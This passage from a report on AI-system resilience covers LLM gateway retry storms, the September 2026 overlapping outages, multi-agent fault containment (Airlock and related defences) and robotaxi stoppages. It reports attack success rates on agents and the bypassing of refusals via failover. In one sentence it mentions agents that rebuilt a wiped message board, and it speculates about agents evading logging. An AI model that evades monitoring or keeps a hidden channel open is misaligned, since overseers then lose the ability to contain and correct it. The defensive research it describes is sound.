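Strict rate limits can also cause a retry storm. Pandey and Singh ran into one when their substitute provider was Google's Gemini, on a free account limited to 15 requests a minute. A simulated failure sent 100 conversations there at once. Gemini accepted a handful and rejected the rest, which all tried again after exactly two seconds. At that pace, 100 conversations can make 3,000 attempts a minute, 200 times the limit. The attempts eventually used up the network connections and crashed the gateway. In a commercial gateway, such a crash would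 also cut off customers whose own provider was working.

Their remedy was to make each wait longer than the last and partly random:

```
wait in seconds = min(30, 2^a + random number between 0 and 1)
```

Here a is the number of earlier retries, so the first wait is between one and two seconds, the second between two and three, and the third between four and five. The longer waits give the provider time to recover, and the random part keeps clients from all retrying at the same instant.

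Pandey and Singh call this remedy necessary and sufficient, but their settings suggest it isn't sufficient. They allowed at most five attempts per request, so a client would give up after just over half a minute. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests need nearly seven minutes, so most would fail however well the clients spaced them. They report final results only with Claude as the substitute provider, so the change of provider may have helped more than the waits did.

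*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes the retry storm differently from *ContinuityBench*. In *Failure Atlas*, a brief server error sets off the storm, clients retry every second, and a quarter of requests fail for good. In *ContinuityBench*, the share of conversations preserved fell to zero. The two accounts may describe different runs, but they are too inconsistent to show how much damage such a storm does in practice, although the mechanism is sound in both. *Failure Atlas* also recommends a circuit breaker in the gateway and adds that providers may charge for the part of an answer produced before a failure, so a storm can lead to charges for answers nobody receives.

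A provider's outage can also leave the gateway broken after the provider recovers. *Failure Atlas* includes a bug report about LiteLLM, which limited how many requests each customer could have in progress at once. When a provider failed, LiteLLM sometimes didn't subtract the failed request from the customer's count. After enough failures, the count reached the limit, and LiteLLM rejected every new request from that customer even though none were in progress.

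### The outages of September 3, 2026

Switching doesn't help if the substitute is down too. On the morning of September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed in overlapping periods. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) together give these times, in Pacific time, and causes:

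| Service | Errors began | Errors ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 AM | 9:16 AM | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 AM | About 10 AM | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 AM | 9:55 AM | A routing error, fixed at 8:17 AM; more errors followed |

Using models from more than one company didn't prevent problems at Cursor, a coding tool, that morning. Cursor blamed them on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

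Shared infrastructure probably explains why Claude and Grok failed together. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage without naming them. Anthropic is a partner and rents capacity at the company's Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX share-offering document quoted by Willison (2026). The two services also began to fail within seven minutes of each other. Claude's errors were recorded first, but status-page times are too approximate to establish the order. Anthropic didn't say which infrastructure had failed, and it also uses other companies' data centres.

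The Memphis outage is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's failure, which began 80 minutes after Claude's and which OpenAI attributed to a different cause. A failure at one of the big cloud companies is also an unlikely cause. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud outage that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

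ITPro also mentions a theory from users on X that people locked out of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. They had more than an hour to switch. But OpenAI fixed the routing error at 8:17, while the other two services were still down, which suggests that new arrivals weren't the main cause. The error messages also suggest this, although they come from machine-written summaries on an outage-tracking site. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists "Overloaded" errors for Claude, as expected after a loss of servers. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists "404" errors, which normally mean that a request reached no valid page.

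But a routing error and an overload can occur together. In another outage, OpenAI found that a change to its routing had sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. Extra users would make that kind of mistake worse. They may also have contributed to the errors on September 3 that came after the routing fix.

Complaints about Google's Gemini are a better hint that users switched providers. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* cites reports that these complaints rose sharply between about 7:45 and 8:15 AM, almost exactly when ChatGPT had its routing error. People leaving ChatGPT may have strained Gemini. But Google confirmed no general outage, and some people may have blamed Gemini for problems with another service.

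Two providers can plausibly be down at the same time by chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. If the two fail independently, Claude is down 0.6% of the time, so about one ChatGPT outage in 170 begins during a Claude outage. If both fail only in the 50 busiest hours of the week, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, the figure is one in 50. Either way, services that fail several times a quarter will eventually have overlapping outages.

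The most likely account is that the Memphis outage stopped Grok and took away some of Claude's capacity, while ChatGPT had a separate fault that happened to fall in the same morning. A few kinds of evidence could confirm or overturn this:

- If Claude's errors were concentrated among requests bound for Memphis, shared infrastructure was the cause.
- If ChatGPT's traffic rose well above a normal Thursday's before 7:43, and gateway logs show requests moving there from Claude, users moving between services played a part.
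- If traffic was normal and an engineer had just changed the routing, ChatGPT's failure was a coincidence.

OpenAI has since published a write-up of its incident, which is the first place to look for the last two.

Switching providers protects users much less if both providers depend on the same infrastructure. With the uptimes above, a company that used only Claude would be without it for 13 hours in 90 days. If the company switched to ChatGPT whenever Claude failed, it would be without both for only about three minutes if their outages were independent, but for at least 78 minutes if a tenth of Claude's downtime came from infrastructure that ChatGPT also needed.

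Customers often can't see such a dependency. On July 23, 2026, failed network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers caused errors in ChatGPT, Codex and its developer service. After service recovered, the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline) disrupted the network again. A backup AI company using the same infrastructure provider might also have gone down twice. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that risk assessments should therefore look beyond AI providers to the infrastructure underneath them.

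### What changes with the substitute

Even a substitute that is up and has room may do the job worse. Suppose the assistant shared by the cold store, the bakery and the lift firm would send 400 temperature settings during a two-hour outage. A missing setting costs an average of $10, because someone has to enter it by hand, and a wrong one costs $500. Doing without the assistant then costs $4,000. A substitute that gets 1% of settings wrong costs $2,000, so it is worth using. One that gets 3% wrong costs $6,000, which is worse than having no assistant at all. The break-even point is:

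```
highest acceptable error rate = cost of a missing action / cost of a wrong action
                              = $10 / $500
                              = 2%
```

A much weaker model is good enough for answering staff questions, where a wrong answer may do little more harm than no answer. So it makes sense to switch some tasks to another provider and stop others.

The operator has to know the substitute's error rate before the outage. It can find out by sending a sample of saved requests to both models and comparing the results, including which tools each model calls. *ContinuityBench* doesn't provide this rate because it tests only recall. For *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh searched the bug reports of three gateways and found none about model behaviour that met their standard of evidence. They think such failures are hard to document because nobody can trace them to a particular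 piece of code, and telling them from a model's normal variation takes large-scale testing.

Switching providers changes the model but not the tools or credentials. The substitute can also change the freezer settings, while following instructions that the company wrote and tested for a different model. The gateway may also garble its tool calls. *Failure Atlas* describes a bug in which LiteLLM gave every tool call in an answer the same number, so the application joined separate instructions into one unusable string. The error appeared only at the next turn, and developers looked for it in the wrong place. LiteLLM has since fixed the bug. An operator could make the tools read-only during a failover until it has tested the substitute with them.

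Safeguards also differ between models. A repair engineer who asks how to override a lift's door lock might get an answer from one model but be refused by another after the switch. Conversely, if the gateway treats a refusal as a failure, it will send a dangerous request on to the next model, which may accept it.

The second provider also receives whatever the conversation contains. If a bakery employee pasted in staff records last week, forwarding the full history sends those records to a company whose storage and training rules the bakery may never have accepted. Leaving out the history avoids this but makes the answers worse. The operator can get customers' consent to both providers in advance, or remove personal details before forwarding anything.

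Switching providers doesn't help when the fault is in the conversation. In the cold store's case, the wrong figure is in the assistant's memory. A gateway that forwards the full history sends that figure to the new model, which will probably set the freezers to minus 8 degrees just as the old one did. Gateways that preserve context better pass on this kind of fault more reliably. The operators have to correct the memory before they switch, or start the new model without it.

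## What if other agents have already used the faulty output?

If other agents have already used a faulty output, isolating the agent that produced it doesn't contain the fault. The other agents may act on the wrong information, save it or pass it on. Operators then have to stop everything that depends on the faulty output, ideally while letting other work continue.

In the smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues, blocking the corrupted schedule after the late alert didn't stop the wrong lamp commands, because the assistant had already read the schedule and kept the error in its memory. Clearing a queue of waiting commands wouldn't have helped much, because the assistant hadn't generated most of them yet. The first wrong command came a median of 7.6 seconds after the alert. Across the tests, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable faulty actions before the alert.

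The company that serves the cold store, the bakery and the lift firm could run into the same problem. Suppose an agent that reads equipment manuals gave the wrong freezer temperature. By the time anyone notices, the assistant has stored the figure, and a maintenance agent has concluded that the freezers still at minus 18 are broken and is about to book an engineer. Stopping the manual-reading agent would not remove the stored figure or correct the maintenance agent's conclusion.

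### How far errors spread

An error can reach a whole team of agents within a few messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in each of six popular multi-agent frameworks an outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams that included reviewers. The researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which it had little reason to doubt, so an error in an ordinary message may spread less.

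Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a simple model. Suppose an agent reads the output of k agents that have adopted the error, and each of them passes it on with probability b. The agent's chance of adopting the error in that round is:

```
1 - (1 - b)^k
```

In teams where all agents read one another's messages, an agent with one affected colleague has an estimated 37% chance of adopting the error in each round (b = 0.37), and an agent with three has an estimated 75% chance. Agents dropped the error at a rate of only about 2.5% a round.

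The damage also depends on where the error starts. In a team built with the LangGraph framework, in which a supervisor directed the other agents, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent. When the error started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7%. Delay makes correction harder. A correction at the second step had to overcome an average of one round of polluted messages, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth step.

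### Isolating only the flagged agent

Several methods try to stop the spread by isolating agents that look faulty. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to classify every agent after each round of discussion, based on what the agents have said and to whom. From the next round on, it blocks all messages from any agent it flags.

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) instead removes the most anomalous agent after each round. On one maths problem, four agents disagreed. GUARDIAN removed one that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, then one that had made something up. The remaining two, half the original team, agreed on the right answer.

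Such methods can work well when agents only talk to each other. In a chain of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, attacks through the agents' tools succeeded 37% of the time after three rounds without G-Safeguard, and 3% of the time with it.

Agents that have picked up an error can keep spreading it after the original source is gone. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, let attacking agents mislead others for one round, then compared a defence against only the attackers with one that also guarded against the misled agents. With the narrower defence, attacks through memory succeeded 11% more often after three rounds, and attacks through tools 30% more often. Their own method replaces the attackers but keeps the misled agents and corrects their replies, so those agents remain available for other work. With GPT-4o-mini, tool attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against this method and 13.1%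 of the time against G-Safeguard.

Zhan and colleagues tested simplified versions of source-only isolation on agents that control devices and publish reports. They ran seven-agent workflows across three sites, each a separate part of the network with its own log. They called a run clean if, after the alert, tainted work didn't cause any outside action it was barred from causing, such as moving a device or sending a payment. Cutting the faulty agent's outgoing links, as G-Safeguard does, kept 12 of the 54 runs with a fault clean. Stopping the agent's whole team, the researchers' stand-in for GUARDIAN, kept 15 clean, and blocking only the faulty output kept three clean.

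This comparison is somewhat unfair to the original methods. G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN recheck the agents after every round, so they might also have caught those that had read the faulty output. In these tests, a single alert identified only the source. Still, each check comes after the agents have acted in that round. That may be soon enough in a debate, where later rounds can correct the answer, but it is too late to stop a command that has already reached a freezer.

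### Tracing the faulty output

Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, looks directly for the agents that read the faulty output. Agents hold no passwords for devices and can't contact each other on their own. Instead, a program at each site relays and logs their messages and device commands. A central coordinator combines these logs into a record of which task read which output.

When an alert names a faulty output, the coordinator traces forward through the record. It applies this rule:

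```
a task is tainted if   it is the flagged source
                  or   it used something from a task
                       that was already tainted at that time
```

Under the timing condition, work done before the fault does not count as tainted. Suppose the company's assistant sends the bakery its settings at 9:00, reads the wrong freezer temperature at 9:05 and sends the lift firm a work plan at 9:10. Of the two outputs, only the work plan is tainted. Everything the assistant does later in the same conversation is also tainted, because the wrong temperature remains in its context.

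The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) connects this idea to work on information flow from the 1970s, which set rules for where sensitive data could go. In ordinary software, a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to another. But a language model rewrites what it reads, and sometimes the input affects only a choice the model makes. If an agent calls a different tool because an email is marked urgent, the call may not contain any words from the email.

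In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) look for this hidden influence by replacing the suspect input with neutral text and checking whether the agent would still have taken the action. Their method also compares meanings and follows information through stored memory. In 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real information flows, and about 92% of the flows it flagged were real. But it examines logs afterwards, so it can't stop an action before it happens.

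Airlock uses a cruder, faster method. Unless a task specifies which inputs it used, Airlock assumes it used everything it received. This covers hidden influence but also marks harmless work as tainted. In a trial with three coding agents, three pieces of text based on an outdated document tainted 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared message board. If operators stop everything marked as tainted, they shift harm onto the people who needed the harmless work.

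Airlock's default response, full quarantine, stops everything marked as tainted. It pauses tainted tasks, blocks anything they try to send and holds their outputs and pending actions. After the late alert in the smart-home service, this stopped all the tainted lamp commands, while the separate automation agent carried out all ten of its own. But users got no more answers from the assistant.

### The cheapest set of blocks

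Selective containment blocks only the routes by which tainted work could cause a protected effect. Airlock maps current tasks, their possible next actions and the switches that could block each action, and it estimates how much healthy work each switch would stop. The coordinator then looks for a minimum cut, the set of switches that blocks every route from tainted work to a protected effect with the lowest estimated loss of healthy work.

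For example, a tainted assistant might be able to switch a lamp and reply to users. Revoking its permission to use the lamp has a cost of 1. Blocking its replies and holding the assistant, which pauses it completely, each have a cost of 5.

| Step | Cost | Stops tainted lamp commands | Stops tainted replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the lamp permission | 1 | Yes | No |
| Block replies | 5 | No | Yes |
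| Revoke the permission and block replies | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hold the assistant | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The minimum cut is to revoke the permission if only the lamp is protected, and to hold the assistant if the replies are protected too. Finding the minimum cut for each route separately would total 6, so the coordinator has to consider the routes together.

The costs are estimates of shifted harm, but unlike the net-benefit calculation for the cold store, the method doesn't weigh them against the harm prevented. It treats a protected effect as something to prevent, however much harm that shifts. If the only way to stop one wrong lamp command were to hold an assistant that served thousands of people, the minimum cut would hold it. Operators therefore need to be careful about what they mark as protected.

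A block also has to take effect in time. Airlock counts a block against an action only if:

```
time now + 0.05 seconds + time for the block to take effect  <  deadline
```

The deadline is the earliest moment the action could happen, and the 0.05 seconds allow for planning. Suppose the assistant could send its next lamp command in one second. Revoking the lamp permission requires sending a message to a busy site, which may take two seconds, while holding the assistant takes 0.4 seconds. Revocation would be less disruptive, but it might arrive too late to stop that command, so the coordinator has to hold the assistant.

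Delays of this length occurred. Zhan and colleagues normally planned for 0.4 seconds, but at the busiest site the slowest 1% of control messages took about 2.3 seconds or more. When they deliberately added four seconds of delay, a version of Airlock that ignored deadlines let a tainted action through in one of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through. One run is weak evidence, but the reasoning behind the rule doesn't depend on it.

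Finding a minimum cut is easy when each block affects one link, but it becomes NP-hard when one step can block links in several places at once, as revoking a credential shared by several agents does. NP-hard means that no known method is efficient on every large case. Most of Airlock's switches are simpler because they are nested. Holding an agent blocks everything it sends, stopping its outside actions blocks part of that, and revoking one permission blocks a smaller part. Zhan and colleagues prove that a standard algorithm finds the exact answer in such cases, and it took about 0.03 milliseconds in their tests. Airlock uses slower exact methods for harder cases.

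An exact answer still depends on accurate estimates of how much healthy work blocking each agent would destroy. Airlock's estimates correlated weakly with the healthy work that containment destroyed (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 is perfect). One reason is that Airlock assumed blocking an idle agent would destroy almost no work, even if the agent had jobs planned for later. In a later check, including expected future work in the estimates raised the correlation to 0.7. An operator who cuts off the lift firm's dispatcher at 3 AM because nobody is using it would make the same mistake if the morning's callouts start at six.

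### Blocking broadly before releasing

Agents keep working while the coordinator calculates the cut. A tainted message may already be on its way to another agent, and logs from different sites reach the coordinator at different times. A cut that would have contained the fault when the alert came may therefore fail to contain it a moment later.

Airlock handles this with "fence-then-prune". It first applies the least disruptive cut it can find and holds new messages and actions from everything the tainted work could still reach. If a deadline is close, it blocks every route it can out of the tainted work. Then it waits until each site has confirmed the blocks and the coordinator has read the logs up to that point. Once the coordinator has checked that no route to a protected effect remains open, Airlock recalculates the cut. It releases a temporary hold only if the remaining blocks are enough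 without it, and it does not restore revoked permissions.

Zhan and colleagues prove that tainted work cannot cause a protected effect after the confirmation if the alert named the true source and every action passes through the logged system. No tainted work did so in the 279 runs that reached confirmation. Confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds, and under 0.6 seconds in nine runs out of ten. When the researchers left out the holds on everything that tainted work could reach, 31 of 400 simulated runs had a leak.

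The proof doesn't cover the time between the alert and the confirmation. Harm can also shift during this time, because healthy tasks next to the tainted ones may have to wait. Few users would notice a wait of a fraction of a second. But if a site loses its connection and can't confirm, Airlock keeps the holds in place until it can.

### How much healthy work survived

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls in two widely used systems, LangGraph and Google's A2A protocol for passing tasks between agents. They used simple programs in place of language models so that every control faced the same work and the same fault. The last column shows the median share of at-risk healthy work that finished without being redone.

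| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, roll back and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Rolling back looks better if redone tasks count as completed, because nearly all the healthy tasks then finished. But LangGraph had to rerun 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. Repeating a payment or an order could harm someone who had nothing to do with the fault, whereas a repeated calculation just takes time.

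The table gives strong evidence for tracing but weak evidence for the minimum cut. Both versions of Airlock were clean every time and kept far more work than cancelling everything. Despite the gap between 83% and 100%, the selective cut kept an average of only 2.9 percentage points more work over 36 matched pairs of runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.46). It also needed about twice as many control messages. A simpler method that chose blocks one at a time did as well as the exact cut in the ordinary workflows.

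The selective cut did much better in one workload with a fast-spreading fault, where tainted tasks took actions nobody had asked for and started up to 200 further tasks. It kept 100% of the healthy work, compared with 54% for full quarantine, and both were clean in every run, but there were only ten pairs of runs. In 1,860 simulated pairs with spreading faults, the selective cut was clean slightly more often but kept 0.76 percentage points less work. Full quarantine is probably the better default, with the selective cut for services where pausing everything tainted would be very disruptive.

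Airlock also worked with real language models. In 161 runs, agents used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby. The models ranged from small open ones to Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. In the runs with a fault, the researchers corrupted one booking, and the model that read it always accepted it. Without containment, 20 runs with four of the models led to 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. With either version of Airlock, there were none. According to the lamps' own records, none of the 704 lamp commands Airlock had held reached a lamp.

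The meeting-room test also shows how full quarantine can harm users. An assistant had six questions to answer about the day's schedule. When the corrupted booking entered at the top of the team, full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering any of them. The assistant had read bad data, but only one question was about the affected room, so with the selective cut it answered the other five correctly. By withholding those five answers, full quarantine shifted harm onto the people who had asked.

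### Replies that nobody protected

The smart-home service had the opposite problem. After the late alert, the selective cut revoked the assistant's permission to control the lamp but let it keep answering users. No tainted command reached the lamp, but users still received an average of about 33 tainted answers a run, about as many as with no containment. The system worked as designed, because Zhan and colleagues had marked the lamp commands as protected effects but not the replies.

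Those 33 answers are missed harm, because users would have received them anyway. They are easy to overlook, since the run counts as clean and the service appears to be up. Such answers can even undo the protection. Suppose the company blocks its assistant from changing the cold store's freezers but leaves the chat open. A worker asks what temperature the freezers should be, reads "minus 8" and turns the dial by hand. Airlock would have no way to stop this, because the worker's change doesn't go through the logged system.

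The choice of which effects to protect mattered even more when the alert came early. The best method was then to block the schedule at its source, which kept all 45 answers correct. Both versions of Airlock blocked the schedule before the assistant read it in only one of five runs, so they averaged nine correct answers. In simulation, the selective cut blocked the schedule in time in all 120 runs when the researchers gave tainted replies no value. When they counted tainted replies as useful work, users received thousands of wrong replies.

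The company could mark as protected only the answers that someone might act on, such as those about temperatures, doses or payments. The assistant could then keep answering questions about holiday pay. But this works only if software can reliably identify the protected answers and block only those. If it can't, the company has to either silence the assistant or put a warning on every reply.

### When tracing fails

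In most of these tests, the alert correctly named the source. Real alerts often start with a symptom, such as a warm freezer. Airlock can trace backwards from a symptom to possible causes, but in all 36 runs it ranked the true source second, behind the task that showed the symptom. Starting containment from the top-ranked task succeeded in 27 runs. The nine failures all came from a workflow where the true source had also fed other branches, which containment never reached.

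Airlock's built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limits. They can't detect a wrong temperature that an agent sends with valid permission, so a person or another system has to catch it.

The log must also be complete. If agents can pass information through an unrecorded channel, tracing stops there, and an agent that used the faulty output appears unaffected. Zhan and colleagues assume that misbehaving agents don't adapt to evade the system. This is reasonable for a corrupted schedule, but less so for capable agents that want to keep communicating. The OpenAI agents that rebuilt their message board after the company wiped it might find a channel that the log doesn't cover.

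Airlock also couldn't keep up with large teams. Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents across 16, 32 and 63 sites, and the single coordinator fell tens of seconds behind in reading the logs. It didn't confirm containment in any of the 22 runs, and only one run was clean. Airlock detected that it lacked the information to declare the incident contained, so it released no holds early, but it couldn't stop actions that happened before their logs arrived. The researchers suggest splitting the reading of logs among several coordinators, but they haven't tested this.

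Within the logging's working range, the seven-agent workflows took between 8.5% less and 8.5% more time than with A2A. A single handover between agents was much slower, often by more than a tenth of a second, but the agents' own work took up most of the time.

### Repairing what the agents remember

Airlock can put a tainted assistant on hold, but it can't remove the wrong figure from the assistant's memory. Until the figure is removed, operators must either keep the assistant on hold, which harms its users more the longer it lasts, or let it keep giving wrong answers. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, warn that shared memory makes rollback much harder for a team of agents than for a single agent.

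Deleting the original error often isn't enough, because the assistant may have already used it to write another note. If someone deletes a wrong temperature, for example, a note saying "the cold store's freezers run too cold" can remain. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, use a provenance record to find such notes. Their method deletes the faulty memory, traces the memories derived from it and keeps any that also rest on an unaffected source. It sets aside derived memories that still contain the faulty fact, then reruns only the steps needed to correct the last answer.

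In a test on 150 shopping, travel and customer support cases where the faulty memories were already known, the method corrected the answer in 85.3% of cases. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, corrected 77.3%. The method kept every healthy memory and made 41.8% fewer calls to the model. But when the agents used their repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative, which redid more of the work. In a second test with 50 cases, the method corrected 68% and the failure came back in 5.9%.

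One probable reason for the relapses is the lenient test for an unaffected source. The test keeps a whole travel plan if the destination has one good source, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. A stricter test would remove more errors, but also more of what users had told the assistant correctly. An operator could use the targeted repair to restore a low-risk service, and keep protected effects blocked until a broader check has finished.

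Repair can also complicate the tracing. In the trial with the coding agents, an agent that read a tainted document in order to fix it became tainted itself, and Airlock recalculated its blocks 23 times during the repair. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting a person declare a corrected document clean. Neither tracing nor memory repair can undo the agents' effects on the outside world, such as frozen stock that has thawed and spoiled.

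## Who is hurt when an AI system that people rely on stops?

Stopping an AI system can hurt the people who rely on it, even when nothing else breaks or slows down. If a bakery uses an AI assistant to set its proving rooms and loses the assistant's settings tool, its dough spoils even though every server is healthy. Extra servers wouldn't help, because the bakery needs another way to set the rooms before the dough spoils.

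The harm depends heavily on how long each person can manage without the system. Suppose a batch of dough lasts 40 minutes, a passenger with chest pains in a stuck lift needs an engineer within ten, and an employee's question about holiday pay can wait until Monday. If the company shuts down the whole service for half an hour, only the passenger is harmed. A two-hour shutdown also ruins the dough, but the employee is still unharmed.

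The passenger has never used the assistant and may not know that it exists. Operators can easily leave people who don't use a system out of their plans, and these people bore some of the worst effects when self-driving taxis stopped in San Francisco.

### A safe state depends on its surroundings

Engineers design many machines to enter a "safe state" when something goes wrong, often by stopping. For self-driving cars, the industry's standard term for this is a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite the name, it only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk may still be high. For example, a car stopped on a bridge or across the exit of a fire station may endanger many more people than one stopped at the kerb.

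In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the standard to include a minimum level of safety, so that stopping in a live traffic lane wouldn't qualify. If a car stops there to wait for human help when a human driver wouldn't, it should arguably count as less automated than its maker says.

If the company disconnects an assistant that controls a cold store's freezers, the freezers might keep their last setting. That is safe at minus 18 degrees but spoils the stock at minus 8. Returning to a fixed setting of minus 18 would be better for freezers, but a proving room needs different temperatures for different doughs, so no single fixed setting would suit it. The company has to choose a safe state for each device before an incident.

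### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported in a filing to its California regulator that 829 of its driverless taxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also waits for confirmation from a remote assistant, a person who advises the car but doesn't drive it. The answer usually comes quickly, but Waymo had only 70 of these assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is enough when the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once.

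Few Waymo cars had trouble in the first hours of the San Francisco power outage. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. By 5:46 PM a Waymo was blocking a fire truck, according to texts from the mayor reported in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 PM and resumed most service the next day.

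Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. KQED and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. There were 829 cars in the area, so each stopped about twice on average. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, such as when a car got stuck behind another vehicle.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining cars, about 60 in all. The 96% would include even a car that blocked a street for half an hour before driving away. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

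According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars also slowed its answers on the hotline.

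Each waiting car was taking a small, automatic containment step. Waiting made the car less likely to cross a junction wrongly, but it shifted harm onto whoever was stuck behind it. The amount of harm is hard to estimate because the blackout had jammed the streets anyway, and the ambulance might have been late without any robotaxis. Neither the city nor Waymo has reported what happened to the patient.

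Suspending Waymo's rides probably did more good than harm. Some people lost their transport on an evening when regional trains and the city's light rail had also cut service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). But the city had advised residents to stay at home. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This cleared the streets, whereas stopping every car where it stood would have blocked more of them.

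Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service earlier, and called the delay an operational management failure. The timeline supports his criticism. Waymo had started recalling some cars at about 3 PM because its own buildings had lost power, but it did not suspend service until almost an hour after requests rose. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

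### The Cruise collision

Waymo's cars in San Francisco caused harm by waiting, while a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, caused harm there on October 2, 2023, by moving out of the way.

A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two investigators' reports that Cruise had commissioned:

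| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her along the road at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | A wheel slips against her legs, and the software begins to slow the car |
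| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Without the wheel slip, it could have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying still depending on the type of collision. The car would have stayed still if the software had classified this collision correctly. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur for the same reason once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

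Pulling over after a crash protects other traffic and keeps the road clear, but in this case it harmed the pedestrian. Koopman thinks public criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded robotaxis blocked streets, might have pushed the designers towards moving quickly. That is speculation, but the incentive did exist. A company that hears complaints only about blocked streets may reduce blockages by accepting the risk of a rarer but more serious harm.

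Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. Two years later, Waymo's cars blocked junctions during a blackout because they were waiting for remote assistance. A car should still wait after a crash, because there may be a person under it and moving can cause irreversible injuries. Few cars crash at the same moment, so an assistant is probably free. In the blackout, hundreds of cars needed the same assistants at once, and the help was for a manoeuvre that Waymo's cars completed at more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car in a blackout should therefore usually treat the junction as a four-way stop and proceed.

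Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running after the collision. California suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, and two days later the company paused all its driverless cars. Koopman argues that it should have taken the whole fleet off the road immediately. Riders would have lost little, since San Francisco has many other ways to get around.

### Robotaxi stoppages in 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than a hundred Baidu robotaxis froze in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered the cars' safety stops. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending the stopped cars.

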